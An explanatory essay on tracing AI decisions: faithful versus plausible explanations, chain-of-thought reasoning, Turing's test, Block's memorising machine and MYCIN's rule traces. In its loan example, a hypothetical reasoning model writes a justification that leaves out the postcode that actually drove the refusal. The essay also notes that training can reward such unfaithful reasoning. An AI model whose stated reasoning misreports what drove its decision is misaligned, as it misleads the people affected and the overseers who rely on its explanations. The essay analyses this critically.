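# How far an AI system's decisions can be traced and reasoned, not only judged by their output

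## What does it mean to make a decision path explicit?

People can judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system only by the answers, recommendations or actions it produces, checking, for example, whether its answers are right or whether the borrowers it approves repay their loans. This is output-only evaluation. They can also try to reconstruct the system's decision path, the sequence of internal steps that in fact led from the input to the decision. Engineers have attempted this since the expert systems of the 1970s, which could list the rules they had applied. Researchers now attempt it with language models, using the apparent reasoning the models write and measurements of their internal numbers. This work raises the practical question of how much of the path anyone can recover, and the philosophical question of whether the path matters for calling a system intelligent or good behaviour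 is enough.

### One refusal, three systems

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to Marta, who earns 900 euros a month, has a steady job and has recently defaulted on two debts. Quite different systems could have produced that refusal.

The simplest way to make a decision path explicit is to use a list of rules. One rule might tell a program to refuse any applicant with a monthly income below 1,000 euros and more than one recent default. If an applicant earns 900 euros a month and has two recent defaults, the program checks both figures against the rule and refuses. If it logs those comparisons, the log is a trace, a record of the steps made while the system runs.

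The bank could instead use a statistical scorer, a formula whose settings a computer has fitted to the records of past borrowers. The scorer gives each applicant a number between 0 and 1, the estimated chance of default, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.6. Marta gets 0.8. A scorer with thousands of settings contains nothing that a loan officer could read as a reason, so the bank runs another program afterwards to divide the score into shares:

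0.4 (starting value) + 0.2 (low income) + 0.3 (recent defaults) − 0.1 (steady job) = 0.8

*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) uses these figures to illustrate feature attribution, a kind of method that gives each input a number for its share in a decision. The result is a post-hoc explanation, which is one constructed after the decision. The four shares add up to the score, but a complex scorer did not calculate the score by adding them. Another program produced that sum to summarize what the scorer did.

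Finally, the bank could give Marta's file to a reasoning model, a language model that writes a long passage of reasoning before it answers. The model writes half a page that weighs the repayments against her income, mentions the defaults and recommends refusal. But suppose the half-page leaves out her postcode, even though the same file with a different postcode would have led to approval.

If Marta asks why the bank refused her, she could be asking about the decision path, the stated reasons given by the system or somebody on its behalf, or a justification, meaning reasons that support the decision whether or not they caused it. One of these can be sound while another is not. The rule list's log matches its path exactly, but the 1,000-euro limit may no longer predict who repays. The reasoning model's half-page might justify the refusal while misreporting what produced it. A scorer might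 respond to the defaults, as it should, while a clerk's letter cites a short credit history that played no part.

A decision can be bad even when we know the full path that led to it. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for an organ-donation queue that weighs all the proper medical factors, but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. People would lose trust in this algorithm because they could understand how it works.

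Babic and colleagues draw on philosophers' distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which actually count in favour of the act. In their example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and gives blood because the transfusion service will test it and notify him, which is easier than visiting his doctor. His motive fully explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since his doctor could run the same test without putting a recipient at risk. They then compare the review of AI decisions to an appeal court, which examines the reasons in a trial judge's opinion, not the judge's private motives. They conclude that a reliable and justifiable system can deserve trust even if nobody can explain it.

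Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that their analogy has an exception, since evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would matter. Marta's postcode looks like a similar case. If it stood in for her ethnicity, good reasons on paper would not settle whether the bank had treated her properly. They could reply that justification also covers the pattern of outcomes, and that a count of refusals by district would reveal the problem. It often would, but a count over thousands of applicants can't show what happened in Marta's own file, which is what she is asking about.

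Tajouri and colleagues define justification slightly differently. For them, an explanation describes how a decision was made, while a justification gives reasons meant to make it acceptable to the person who receives it. By acceptance they mean reasoned agreement, not mere acquiescence. Even so, an applicant may accept weak reasons or reject strong ones, so her acceptance is poor evidence that the reasons are good.

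### Faithful, plausible, complete

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of an explanation that earlier research had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what drove the decision, and plausibility is how convincing it is to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg show that the two can vary independently by describing a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon do better with these highlights than without them, because they learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided.

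Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of explanations measure only plausibility, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already know how the model worked and wouldn't need the explanation. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge might read a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistake the attached explanation for the model's real grounds. They are also suspicious of systems whose designers call them interpretable by construction, because that claim still has to be checked.

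They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the process it describes, so it loses information, and a determined critic will nearly always find an input on which the two differ. The useful question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs.

An explanation can leave information out without saying anything false. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) borrows two terms from logic for this difference. Soundness is the extent to which everything in the explanation is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is the extent to which the explanation covers the system ("the whole truth"). The researchers varied the two separately in explanations of a music recommender, which chose songs using a hundred decision trees, or branching series of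 questions about a song's features. To lower soundness, they described a single tree with one question, fitted to imitate the hundred. To lower completeness, they showed a participant only five of the fifteen similar listeners whose habits had shaped the recommendations. Those five were real, so the shorter list was still accurate.

An explanation can therefore omit much and still contain nothing false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) makes this argument for language models. A model's computation is spread across many units at once, so describing it in sentences means leaving things out, and omitting one factor does not prove the rest of the account false. That seems right, but only up to a point. If a letter accurately listed Marta's income and defaults as minor factors but left out the postcode that decided the matter, it would mislead her even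 though every sentence was true, because people expect a list of reasons to include the main one.

Measuring any of this is difficult. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem: researchers rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions, and the results vary with the task and the model. The term is also ambiguous. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that some research on fabricated answers uses "faithfulness" to mean fidelity to the user's input rather than to the decision process.

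### From a file to an answer

A neural network consists of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the results, usually makes a small adjustment such as turning negative values into zero, and passes on the new number, called its activation. If Marta's bank uses a network as its scorer, her income and defaults enter the first layer as numbers, and 0.8 comes out of the last. The activations change from one applicant to the next, but the weights stay the same. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's outputs with known results and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, so nobody writes the steps that the finished network uses to turn a file into a score.

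A language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a passage, it computes the probability of every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. This procedure affects the model's answers. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. The likely cause is that 30 appears more often in ordinary text. Someone counting one letter at a time would not show such a gap, so the errors reveal something about the model's procedure that correct answers alone would not.

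A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes as intermediate steps before its final answer. In an example from Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), a model asked for the total number of pamphlets in boxes of several sizes can first write out the sum it needs and then solve it. Writing these steps can be part of the computation. A single run of the network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can complete, but each written token becomes input for the next run. The model can therefore use its own text as an external memory, as Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Opening the Black Box*. They call reasoning that stays within the activations implicit and reasoning that the model writes out explicit, though one decision can involve both.

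*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) diagrams the possible routes. In faithful reasoning, the prompt P influences the answer A through the chain of thought C (P → C → A). In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt influences the answer directly, bypassing the text (P → A). Marta's postcode may have influenced the answer directly. It could also have done so through the half-page without being mentioned there, for instance by making the assessment of her income harsher. Zaman and Srivastava found influences of this second kind in their experiments, so a text can be part of the decision path and still describe it poorly.

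Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. They give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations or coding tasks, and have it write many chains of thought for each. When a chain ends in the correct answer, it receives a reward, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make similar text more likely. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final answer. Training therefore tends to favor chains that help the model reach correct answers, but a chain that misdescribes the model's computation receives the same reward as an accurate one if both end in the same correct answer.

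### The level at which a path exists

Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who studied vision, argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels. The computational level covers what the device computes and why. In his example, a cash register adds because the rules that shoppers expect (the order of the goods makes no difference, a refund cancels a purchase) define addition. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the device does this. The register might use decimal numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds 9. The level of implementation covers the physical parts, such as wheels or transistors. A child adding with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register, even though the physical materials are completely different.

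A decision path belongs to Marr's level of representation and algorithm. Evaluating only outputs stays at the computational level, which *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a proposal for assessing AI consciousness, equates with input-output behaviour. In Marr's own account, the computational level also includes an explanation of why the computation suits the task. For a lender, that explanation would be close to a justification of its policy.

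A programmer chose the algorithm in the rule list and can point to it. A neural network acquires its algorithms in training, and Ku and colleagues note that these have no obvious location in the network. An engineer with access to the bank's network could still record every activation that Marta's file produced. That trace would be accurate and almost complete, but useless to a loan officer.

In Marr's account, every representation makes some information explicit and pushes other information into the background. Thirty-seven, for example, is 37 in decimal notation and 100101 in binary. Decimal notation makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, and binary does the reverse. Making a decision path explicit therefore means redescribing its steps so that a person can see which of them mattered, though any such description will leave something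 else harder to see.

An investigator also cannot deduce the path from the outputs alone. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Marr's cash register example counts against this assumption, because several algorithms can carry out the same addition. Two lending systems could likewise agree on every application ever submitted but reach their decisions by different procedures. They would be equally intelligent if intelligence is a matter of behaviour, but might not be if it depends on the procedure.

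## Can intelligence be judged by behaviour alone?

Behaviourism about intelligence is the view that a system's intelligence consists in what it does or could do, whatever procedure it uses. Philosophers have mostly debated this view using examples of conversation, because the mathematician Alan Turing proposed conversation as a test for thinking machines in 1950.

### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman answer an interrogator's typed questions from another room. The man tries to pass as the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. A computer then takes the man's place, and the interrogator has to tell the computer from the human. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when the man played. He expected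 that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes of questioning.

Turing offered the imitation game only as a sufficient condition for thinking. He conceded that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it lost, but said nobody need worry about that if some machine won.

One objection Turing answered came from Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Manchester. In a 1949 lecture, Jefferson said he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. His demand concerned what produced the poem, which might not be clear from the poem itself. Turing replied that, taken strictly, this demand means the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine. He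 added that the same would hold for other people, yet we follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks".

Turing then compared his game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it parrot-fashion. His imaginary examiner asks a poet why the first line of a sonnet has "a summer's day" and not "a spring day". The poet answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would, but nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and the poet replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine an "easy contrivance" if it could keep this up. He took that phrase to mean devices such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on.

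Turing's reply works against the demand that we feel what the machine feels. It does not show that inner processes are irrelevant, because examiners use oral examinations to learn how a student arrives at answers. Comparing his test to an oral examination works only if a machine that replays recorded answers could not pass the questioning.

### The judge's part in the verdict

Most commentators have read Turing as a behaviourist, but the philosopher Diane Proudfoot disagrees. In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), she points out that Turing's imitation game measures how often an interrogator makes a mistake, which would be a poor way to measure a machine because the interrogator may be gullible. A behaviourist could set the computer some tasks and would not need a human rival or deception.

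Her main evidence is a 1948 report in which Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". He wrote that how far we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing's properties. Proudfoot's earlier article, *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, includes a fuller passage, in which Turing adds that one man might consider an object intelligent while another did not, because the second had found out the rules of its behaviour. If Turing was right, showing how a system reaches its decisions could itself make people see it as less intelligent.

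Proudfoot takes Turing to mean that intelligence is a response-dependent concept, as some philosophers believe colour and beauty are. Whether such a concept applies to something depends partly on how normal observers respond to it under normal conditions. On her reading, a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an imitation game with no restriction on topic. "Average" excludes experts on machines, and "in the actual world" excludes machines that are merely conceivable.

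According to Proudfoot, the philosopher Michael Wheeler objects that her interpretation assumes a particular version of response-dependence. For colour, one version is that being red consists in looking red to normal viewers in good light. Another is that viewers' responses merely pick out a property the surface has even when nobody is looking, perhaps a way of reflecting light. If intelligence resembled colour on the second version, the interrogator's response would help us find a property of the machine, possibly its internal organisation, but would not help to make the machine intelligent. Proudfoot's conclusion that no computational structure is enough for thinking by itself seems to require the first version. Turing's 1948 remark is about how far we *regard* something as intelligent, which is compatible with both versions.

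### Block's conversation machine

The philosopher Ned Block wanted to refute the strongest version of behaviourism about intelligence, so he first improved the behaviourist definition. By "intelligence" he meant the possession of thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) started with the crude definition that being intelligent simply means passing Turing's test. On that definition the test can never be wrong, but a thinking machine might fail because of a blown fuse, and a stupid one might pass by luck. Block therefore considered the disposition to pass the test instead of any single result.

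Next, Block removed the human judge, who might reject a thinking machine for its mechanical style or accept a mindless one. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords such as "father" and turning the user's sentences into questions. It had only about two hundred lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. To avoid relying on judges, Block granted the behaviourist the doubtful claim that a "sensible" reply can be defined purely in terms of behaviour.

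Finally, he replaced the disposition with a capacity, since a paralysed person, or one who prefers to play dumb, can be intelligent without being disposed to answer. The result, which he called the neo-Turing Test conception, defines intelligence as "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any sequence of remarks. This definition avoids the usual objections to behaviourism. An actor can perfectly pretend to be in pain, for example, but it is hard to see how anything unintelligent could perfectly pretend to be intelligent.

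Block then described a machine that does. A typist can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A very large team of programmers, given enough time, could list all those in which one party's contributions are sensible. They might base the replies on a definite personality, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. The machine stores the list and works as follows:

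1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds every stored conversation that begins with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types C.
4. The machine finds every conversation that begins with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

The machine replies sensibly to whatever the interrogator types, so it is intelligent by the neo-Turing definition. But Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for exactly that conversation. Block concludes that the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence. He holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

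Psychologism does not require every intelligent being to think as humans do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. He says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His machine shows only that at least one kind of processing is too poor to count as intelligent. He admits that he can't say exactly what "richness" the machine lacks, but suggests that it may involve applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving.

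Block uses the example of Jones to answer critics who might say he has merely given "intelligent" a new meaning. Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We stop admiring him when we learn his method, which suggests that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances. But the example supports Block less than he supposes, because a behaviourist can explain our change of mind by pointing out that Jones would presumably lose to either grandmaster alone. Block's machine has no such weakness during its hour-long test.

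Block also describes a robot containing a small man who speaks only Chinese and has a manual describing your psychological mechanisms. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, the man works out what sound you would make and has the robot say "Heraclitus". He doesn't understand the question or the answer. The philosopher John Searle had published a similar example, the Chinese room, in 1980. In it, someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules for manipulating the symbols. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Block draws the weaker conclusion that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent, and that others fail to be intelligent because the causal relations among their states do not mirror those among ours.

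### The size of the machine

Block knew that nobody could build his machine. He assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that English has 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's test would use about a hundred of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

Block replied that the machine need only be logically possible. The neo-Turing conception is a claim about what intelligence is, and a single coherent counterexample refutes such a claim, even if the laws of physics prevent anyone from building the machine. His argument therefore requires only that the machine is conceivable and that we are right to judge it unintelligent.

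By a conservative estimate, English text carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of sensible strings. Even a short conversation of 500 characters, or about a hundred words, could therefore be any of roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ (3 × 10¹⁵⁰) strings.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation such a machine could manage. Suppose that its store is a sphere of radius *r* that holds α*r*³ bits, and that conversation runs at β bits per second. The number of conversations doubles with every bit, so the store runs out after

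*t* = log₂(α*r*³) / β seconds.

For β, Shieber took ordinary speech of 200 words a minute, with five characters to a word and one bit to a character, or about 16.7 bits per second. For α, he allowed one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, which he calls a gross overestimate. His calculations give these limits (the character counts follow from his rate of speech):

| Store | Longest test | Characters |
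|---|---|---|
| As large as the universe | 36.6 seconds | 610 |
| Ten times that radius | 37.2 seconds | 620 |
| Largest store that light can cross and return from in time | 26.9 seconds | 449 |
| As large as the Earth | 25.2 seconds | 420 |
| One mile in radius | 23.1 seconds | 385 |
| One mile in radius, a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds | 94 |

Enlarging the store hardly helps, because the length of test it can cover grows only with the logarithm of its size. Making the radius ten times larger makes the volume a thousand times larger, which adds only about ten characters. The machine also can't answer within half a minute if it has to consult a store billions of light years away. This limits the useful store to a radius of at most 13.5 light seconds, which is too small for the 500-character exchange. Turing's five-minute test would require storing about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ strings.

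Block had suggested a design that needs less storage, a branching tree in which the programmers store just one reply to each possible remark. The number of possibilities then grows only with the interrogator's words. If the interrogator types half the characters, the exponent halves, so a store of a given size covers a conversation about twice as long. Even a store as large as the universe would cover little more than a minute of conversation.

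Shieber concludes that the objection from memorising machines is invalid, because a test short enough for such a machine to pass would not be a real test. That conclusion seems too strong as a reply to Block's main argument, which never assumed that the machine could physically exist. Shieber's argument does undermine Block's secondary claim that some version of the machine might be physically possible. Block imagined infinitely divisible matter, in which scribes the size of electrons write the strings on ever smaller tapes. He also hoped that a restricted vocabulary and programming tricks would reduce the memory needed. Shieber's limit on storage rules out the scribes. Saving memory would also help little, because the length of conversation a machine can memorise grows only with the logarithm of its storage.

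In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) tried to reconcile the philosophers' view that the test is hopelessly flawed with the strong intuition that it would be mere orneriness to deny intelligence to a machine that really passed. In a short version for AI researchers, he grants that intelligence doesn't follow logically from passing, but argues that the test can reveal whether the further conditions for intelligence hold. His calculation supports this, since a machine that talks sensibly for an hour can't be consulting a list of every conversation and must be doing something else. This restores the test as practical evidence about what goes on inside a machine, which is how a believer in psychologism would want to use it.

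This evidence also has limits. Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2015), in *A clarification on Turing's test and its implications for machine intelligence*, prove that no finite set of questions can establish that a system computes a given function. A system could answer every question in the test correctly and still give a wrong answer to a question the examiner did not ask. They argue that finite tests can still justify great confidence if a candidate cannot easily pass without mastering the subject. Their proof would not apply to an examiner who could ask every question, but Block's machine would still fool that examiner.

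Other philosophers have tried to exclude the machine by amending the test. Pruss (2024) suggests limiting a machine's memory to within an order of magnitude of human memory. Daniel Dennett, responding to an early version of Block's argument, proposed that sensible replies show intelligence only if the system avoids an exponential explosion in searching for them. Both amendments would exclude a machine that picks its replies from a list of conversations. But Block pointed out that Dennett, by setting a condition on how the system produces its replies, had already conceded psychologism. Pruss's limit also concerns the machine's internals, though much more crudely.

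### Is the machine's behaviour really flawless?

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. He argues that the example therefore supports a version of behaviourism. Following Wittgenstein, he says that inner processes may be chaotic as far as psychology is concerned.

Even if every reply is sensible, the machine's behaviour may be flawed because the programmers fixed the replies in advance, so it can't discuss this morning's news or a noise in the corridor. Block answered the first difficulty by noting that an intelligent castaway would know nothing of recent events either. To deal with surroundings in general, he extended the machine to a robot. A camera that records black and white dots can deliver only a finite number of pictures in an hour, and an intelligent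 being could have eyes like that. If all its senses worked in a similar way, programmers could in principle list every possible sequence of inputs together with a fitting action, such as turning the robot's head at the noise.

A behaviourist would then have to find a fault that never appears in anything the robot says or does. She could argue that the robot only plays back its sentences and doesn't really assert them. That may be true, but the difference seems to lie in how the system produces the sentences, which is Block's point. The objection weakens the idea that typed conversation is enough more than it weakens psychologism.

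A behaviourist could also deny Block's premise and call the robot intelligent. Most people's intuition is that it isn't, but nobody has experience of a machine with 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored conversations. Block warns that intuitions about imaginary minds are easy to manipulate. He tries to support this one by tracing it to the extreme simplicity of the machine's processing. In a footnote he says that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident, without programmers supplying its replies.

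### Language models and the list

A language model also draws on text that people wrote. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes such a model, to a first approximation, as "super-autocomplete", a system that continues a passage as people might have continued it. The model can seem like a smaller version of Block's machine.

Shieber's arithmetic shows that a language model can't literally be a list of stored conversations. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each, or about 2⁴⁴ bits in all. A list of conversations that size would run out after 44 characters, or about nine words. Language models hold far longer conversations, including many that nobody has had before. Training can't store a reply to each of them, so it compresses the text into patterns that many passages share. The model can use those patterns to continue passages it has never encountered. It therefore has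 no stored answer to look up when Marta's bank submits her file.

Block's complaint about borrowed intelligence did not cover every machine. If engineers built in general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, he wrote, the resulting intelligence would belong to the machine. Training gives a language model at least some ability to learn patterns and apply them to new cases, so it can make a pun that no programmer thought of beforehand. But a model can also reproduce a pun it has memorised, which is then as unoriginal as any from Block's machine. His complaint may therefore apply to some of a model's replies and not to others.

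Showing that a system does not rely on a complete list of stored conversations does not show that its processing is sophisticated enough for intelligence. Block also imagined a hybrid that combined a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's, and he thought it might do as well as most people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation. Some of a language model's behaviour could come from a similar mix. The letter-counting errors that Ku and colleagues reported suggest that GPT-4 sometimes relied on how common a number is instead of counting the letters, as a person would.

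A language model is perhaps closer to the robot that works out what you would say than to the list, since developers first train it to predict what people would write. Block thought that such a robot would simulate your thoughts without having them, but he called that part of his case incomplete. The comparison is also imperfect, because his robot starts with a description of your psychology, whereas a language model has to learn whatever it uses from text. Psychologism doesn't settle whether a language model is intelligent, but it implies that the answer depends partly on what the weights compute, which good conversation does not fully reveal.

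Rapaport separates three questions about language models: whether they have passed the Turing Test, whether they passed in the right way (for example, by processes like human cognition), and whether they are intelligent. He considers the first ill-formed because there are many Turing-like tests and the results depend on the judge. Credulous judges chat with a model and take it for an intelligent partner, while incredulous judges, typically experts, probe for whatever they think intelligence requires and find it missing. People can also act as judges without knowing it, as when someone accepts the AI-written summary at the top of a Google search and so implicitly treats it as equal to a knowledgeable person's reply.

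Rapaport agrees with Turing that whether we take a model to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is. He adds that a model's answers are still not trustworthy, and that passing a test has no bearing on the social and moral issues of taking them at face value. His second question therefore seems worth asking whether or not we call the model intelligent. One model might refuse Marta after weighing her repayments against her income, and another because her file resembled old refusals. Both might write the same half-page, but they could treat the next unusual applicant very differently. Tests of reasoning, proposed in place of tests of conversation, use unfamiliar problems to try to expose such differences, but a loan officer who sees only the half-page can't tell which model wrote it.

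## How did expert systems explain their conclusions?

An expert system is a program that applies rules obtained from human specialists. Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford University built the best-known one, MYCIN, in the 1970s to advise doctors on blood infections and meningitis. The doctor answered MYCIN's questions about a patient, and the program identified organisms that might be causing the illness and recommended antibiotics. It could also display the rules behind its questions and conclusions, so a doctor could inspect much of the reasoning behind its advice.

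### Working backwards from a goal

MYCIN's medical knowledge was stored as about 400 if-then rules. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces one of the shortest, Rule 009. Under this rule, if an organism is Gram-negative (it loses the dye in a standard laboratory test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number for how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

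MYCIN started from a goal, such as identifying the organism, then looked up every rule whose conclusion was relevant to that goal and checked the rule's conditions. If a condition required a missing fact, finding that fact became a new goal, with its own rules to try. When no rule could supply the fact, MYCIN prompted the doctor for it. Programmers call this backward chaining because the program works from a goal back to the facts it needs.

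One of the consultations that Scott and colleagues reproduce includes these steps:

1. MYCIN's goal is to identify an organism grown from a patient's blood.
2. Rule 003 could help, but it requires the organism's category.
3. Rule 037 could supply the category. If the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, then there is evidence of 0.8 that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.
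4. MYCIN already has the first three facts but no rule for finding out where the patient caught the infection. It therefore puts this to the doctor as question 15.

If the doctor answers that the patient caught the infection elsewhere, Rule 037 succeeds. Its conclusion would have a certainty of 0.8 only if every condition were certain, but the condition that the organism can grow with or without oxygen has a certainty of just 0.8. MYCIN therefore multiplies the two figures, records the category with a certainty of 0.64 and returns to Rule 003.

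Several rules could support the same conclusion. Suppose that one gives *E. coli* a certainty factor of 0.6 and another gives it 0.4. The first leaves a gap of 0.4 before full certainty, and the second closes four-tenths of that gap:

0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76

The result is the same whichever rule comes first, and supporting evidence cannot raise the total above 1. In one consultation, a doctor's suggestion gave *E. coli* a factor of 0.3, and three rules then increased it in turn to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74.

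This arithmetic treats each rule as separate evidence, so MYCIN may count a fact twice if two rules depend on it. Clancey reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that many of the factors reflected both likelihood and how important it was to consider an organism when choosing treatment. A doctor who saw 0.8 couldn't tell how much each had contributed.

### Asking WHY and HOW

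MYCIN's explanations began partly as a way to find programming errors. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team realised that an English version would show doctors why MYCIN was asking a question. They could translate the rules automatically because all the rules used the same 60 or so building blocks, and each block needed only one translation template.

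Randall Davis then turned RULE into two commands, WHY and HOW, as part of his work on the TEIRESIAS program. Both commands used a history tree, which recorded each goal, the rules MYCIN had tried for it, and why any rule had failed.

MYCIN responded to WHY by moving up the tree. If a doctor typed it at question 15, MYCIN replied that the doctor's answer would help determine the organism's category. It also displayed Rule 037, separating the three conditions it had already established from the one it still needed to check. If the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN moved up another level and explained that it needed the category to identify the organism with Rule 003.

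The HOW command moved down MYCIN's reasoning tree, from a conclusion to the rule or answer that supported it. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, it cited Rule 027. For the Gram stain, it replied that the doctor had supplied that fact in answer to question 11.

A doctor could also type questions in English, which the program matched against about 50 sentence patterns. Some questions were about conclusions MYCIN had not reached. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN found the one rule that could have identified it, Rule 033, and reported that this rule required a round organism, but the patient's was definitely a rod. Marta might want this kind of answer from her bank, since it would tell her which condition for approval she had not met.

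Davis designed TEIRESIAS mainly to help medical experts add rules to MYCIN. To do this, it automatically generated rule models, which summarised what groups of rules had in common. One model showed that rules for identifying *Pseudomonas* usually relied on where the sample came from, the Gram stain and the organism's shape. MYCIN could therefore describe its general approach to *Pseudomonas* before listing individual rules. Davis also introduced meta-rules, which controlled the order in which MYCIN used its other rules. For a pelvic abscess, one meta-rule put rules about Enterobacteriaceae ahead of rules about Gram-positive rods.

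MYCIN's traces were highly faithful because the program displayed the same rules it had used to reach its conclusions. But the traces covered only part of the decision path, because the explanation routines could read the medical rules but not the code that decided which rule to try next. Programmers had written their own knowledge of that code into the routines, so the explanations could have become false if an engineer changed the code without updating the routines.

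WHY also left out the reason MYCIN was asking the doctor for a fact instead of inferring it. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983), in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, point out that MYCIN sometimes asked because its rules had failed to supply the fact, and sometimes because it always asked for that fact before trying any rules. The explanation went straight to the medical rule. Most doctors probably didn't mind the omission, but it might have bothered an engineer trying to find out why MYCIN asked so many questions.

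### What Clancey's students could not learn

William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, expected its rules to also be good teaching material. He built GUIDON, a program that discussed MYCIN's cases with medical students, and had it running by early 1979. GUIDON combined MYCIN's medical rules with about 200 teaching rules that determined, for example, when to give a hint or ask for a hypothesis.

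In *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, Clancey (1986) describes an exchange that changed his view of MYCIN. A student suggested that *Neisseria meningitidis* might be causing an infection and gave the patient's age, 34, as the reason. One of MYCIN's rules linked ages between 15 and 55 with *Neisseria*, but GUIDON replied that the patient's age was not evidence for this conclusion, because MYCIN had not yet established the rule's other conditions.

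The student's reasoning was sensible, but GUIDON could not recognise that age was the main evidence in this rule. Another rule pointed to *Diplococcus*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, if a patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. The evidence there was the alcoholism, and the age condition only stopped MYCIN from asking whether a child drank too much. Both rules listed age as one condition among several, with nothing to mark the difference in its role.

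Clancey then studied the rules more closely and found that they lacked much of what a student would need. His clearest example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under 8. The drug binds to growing bones and teeth and can permanently blacken the teeth. MYCIN contained the rule but not this reason.

Suppose MYCIN rejects tetracycline for a six-year-old girl. A trace would correctly show that it did so because she was under 8. From the trace, her doctor could learn which rule MYCIN applied, but not the reason for the rule. A justification would add that tetracycline can stain developing teeth. This would also help the doctor decide when to break the rule, such as when no other available drug can treat a life-threatening infection.

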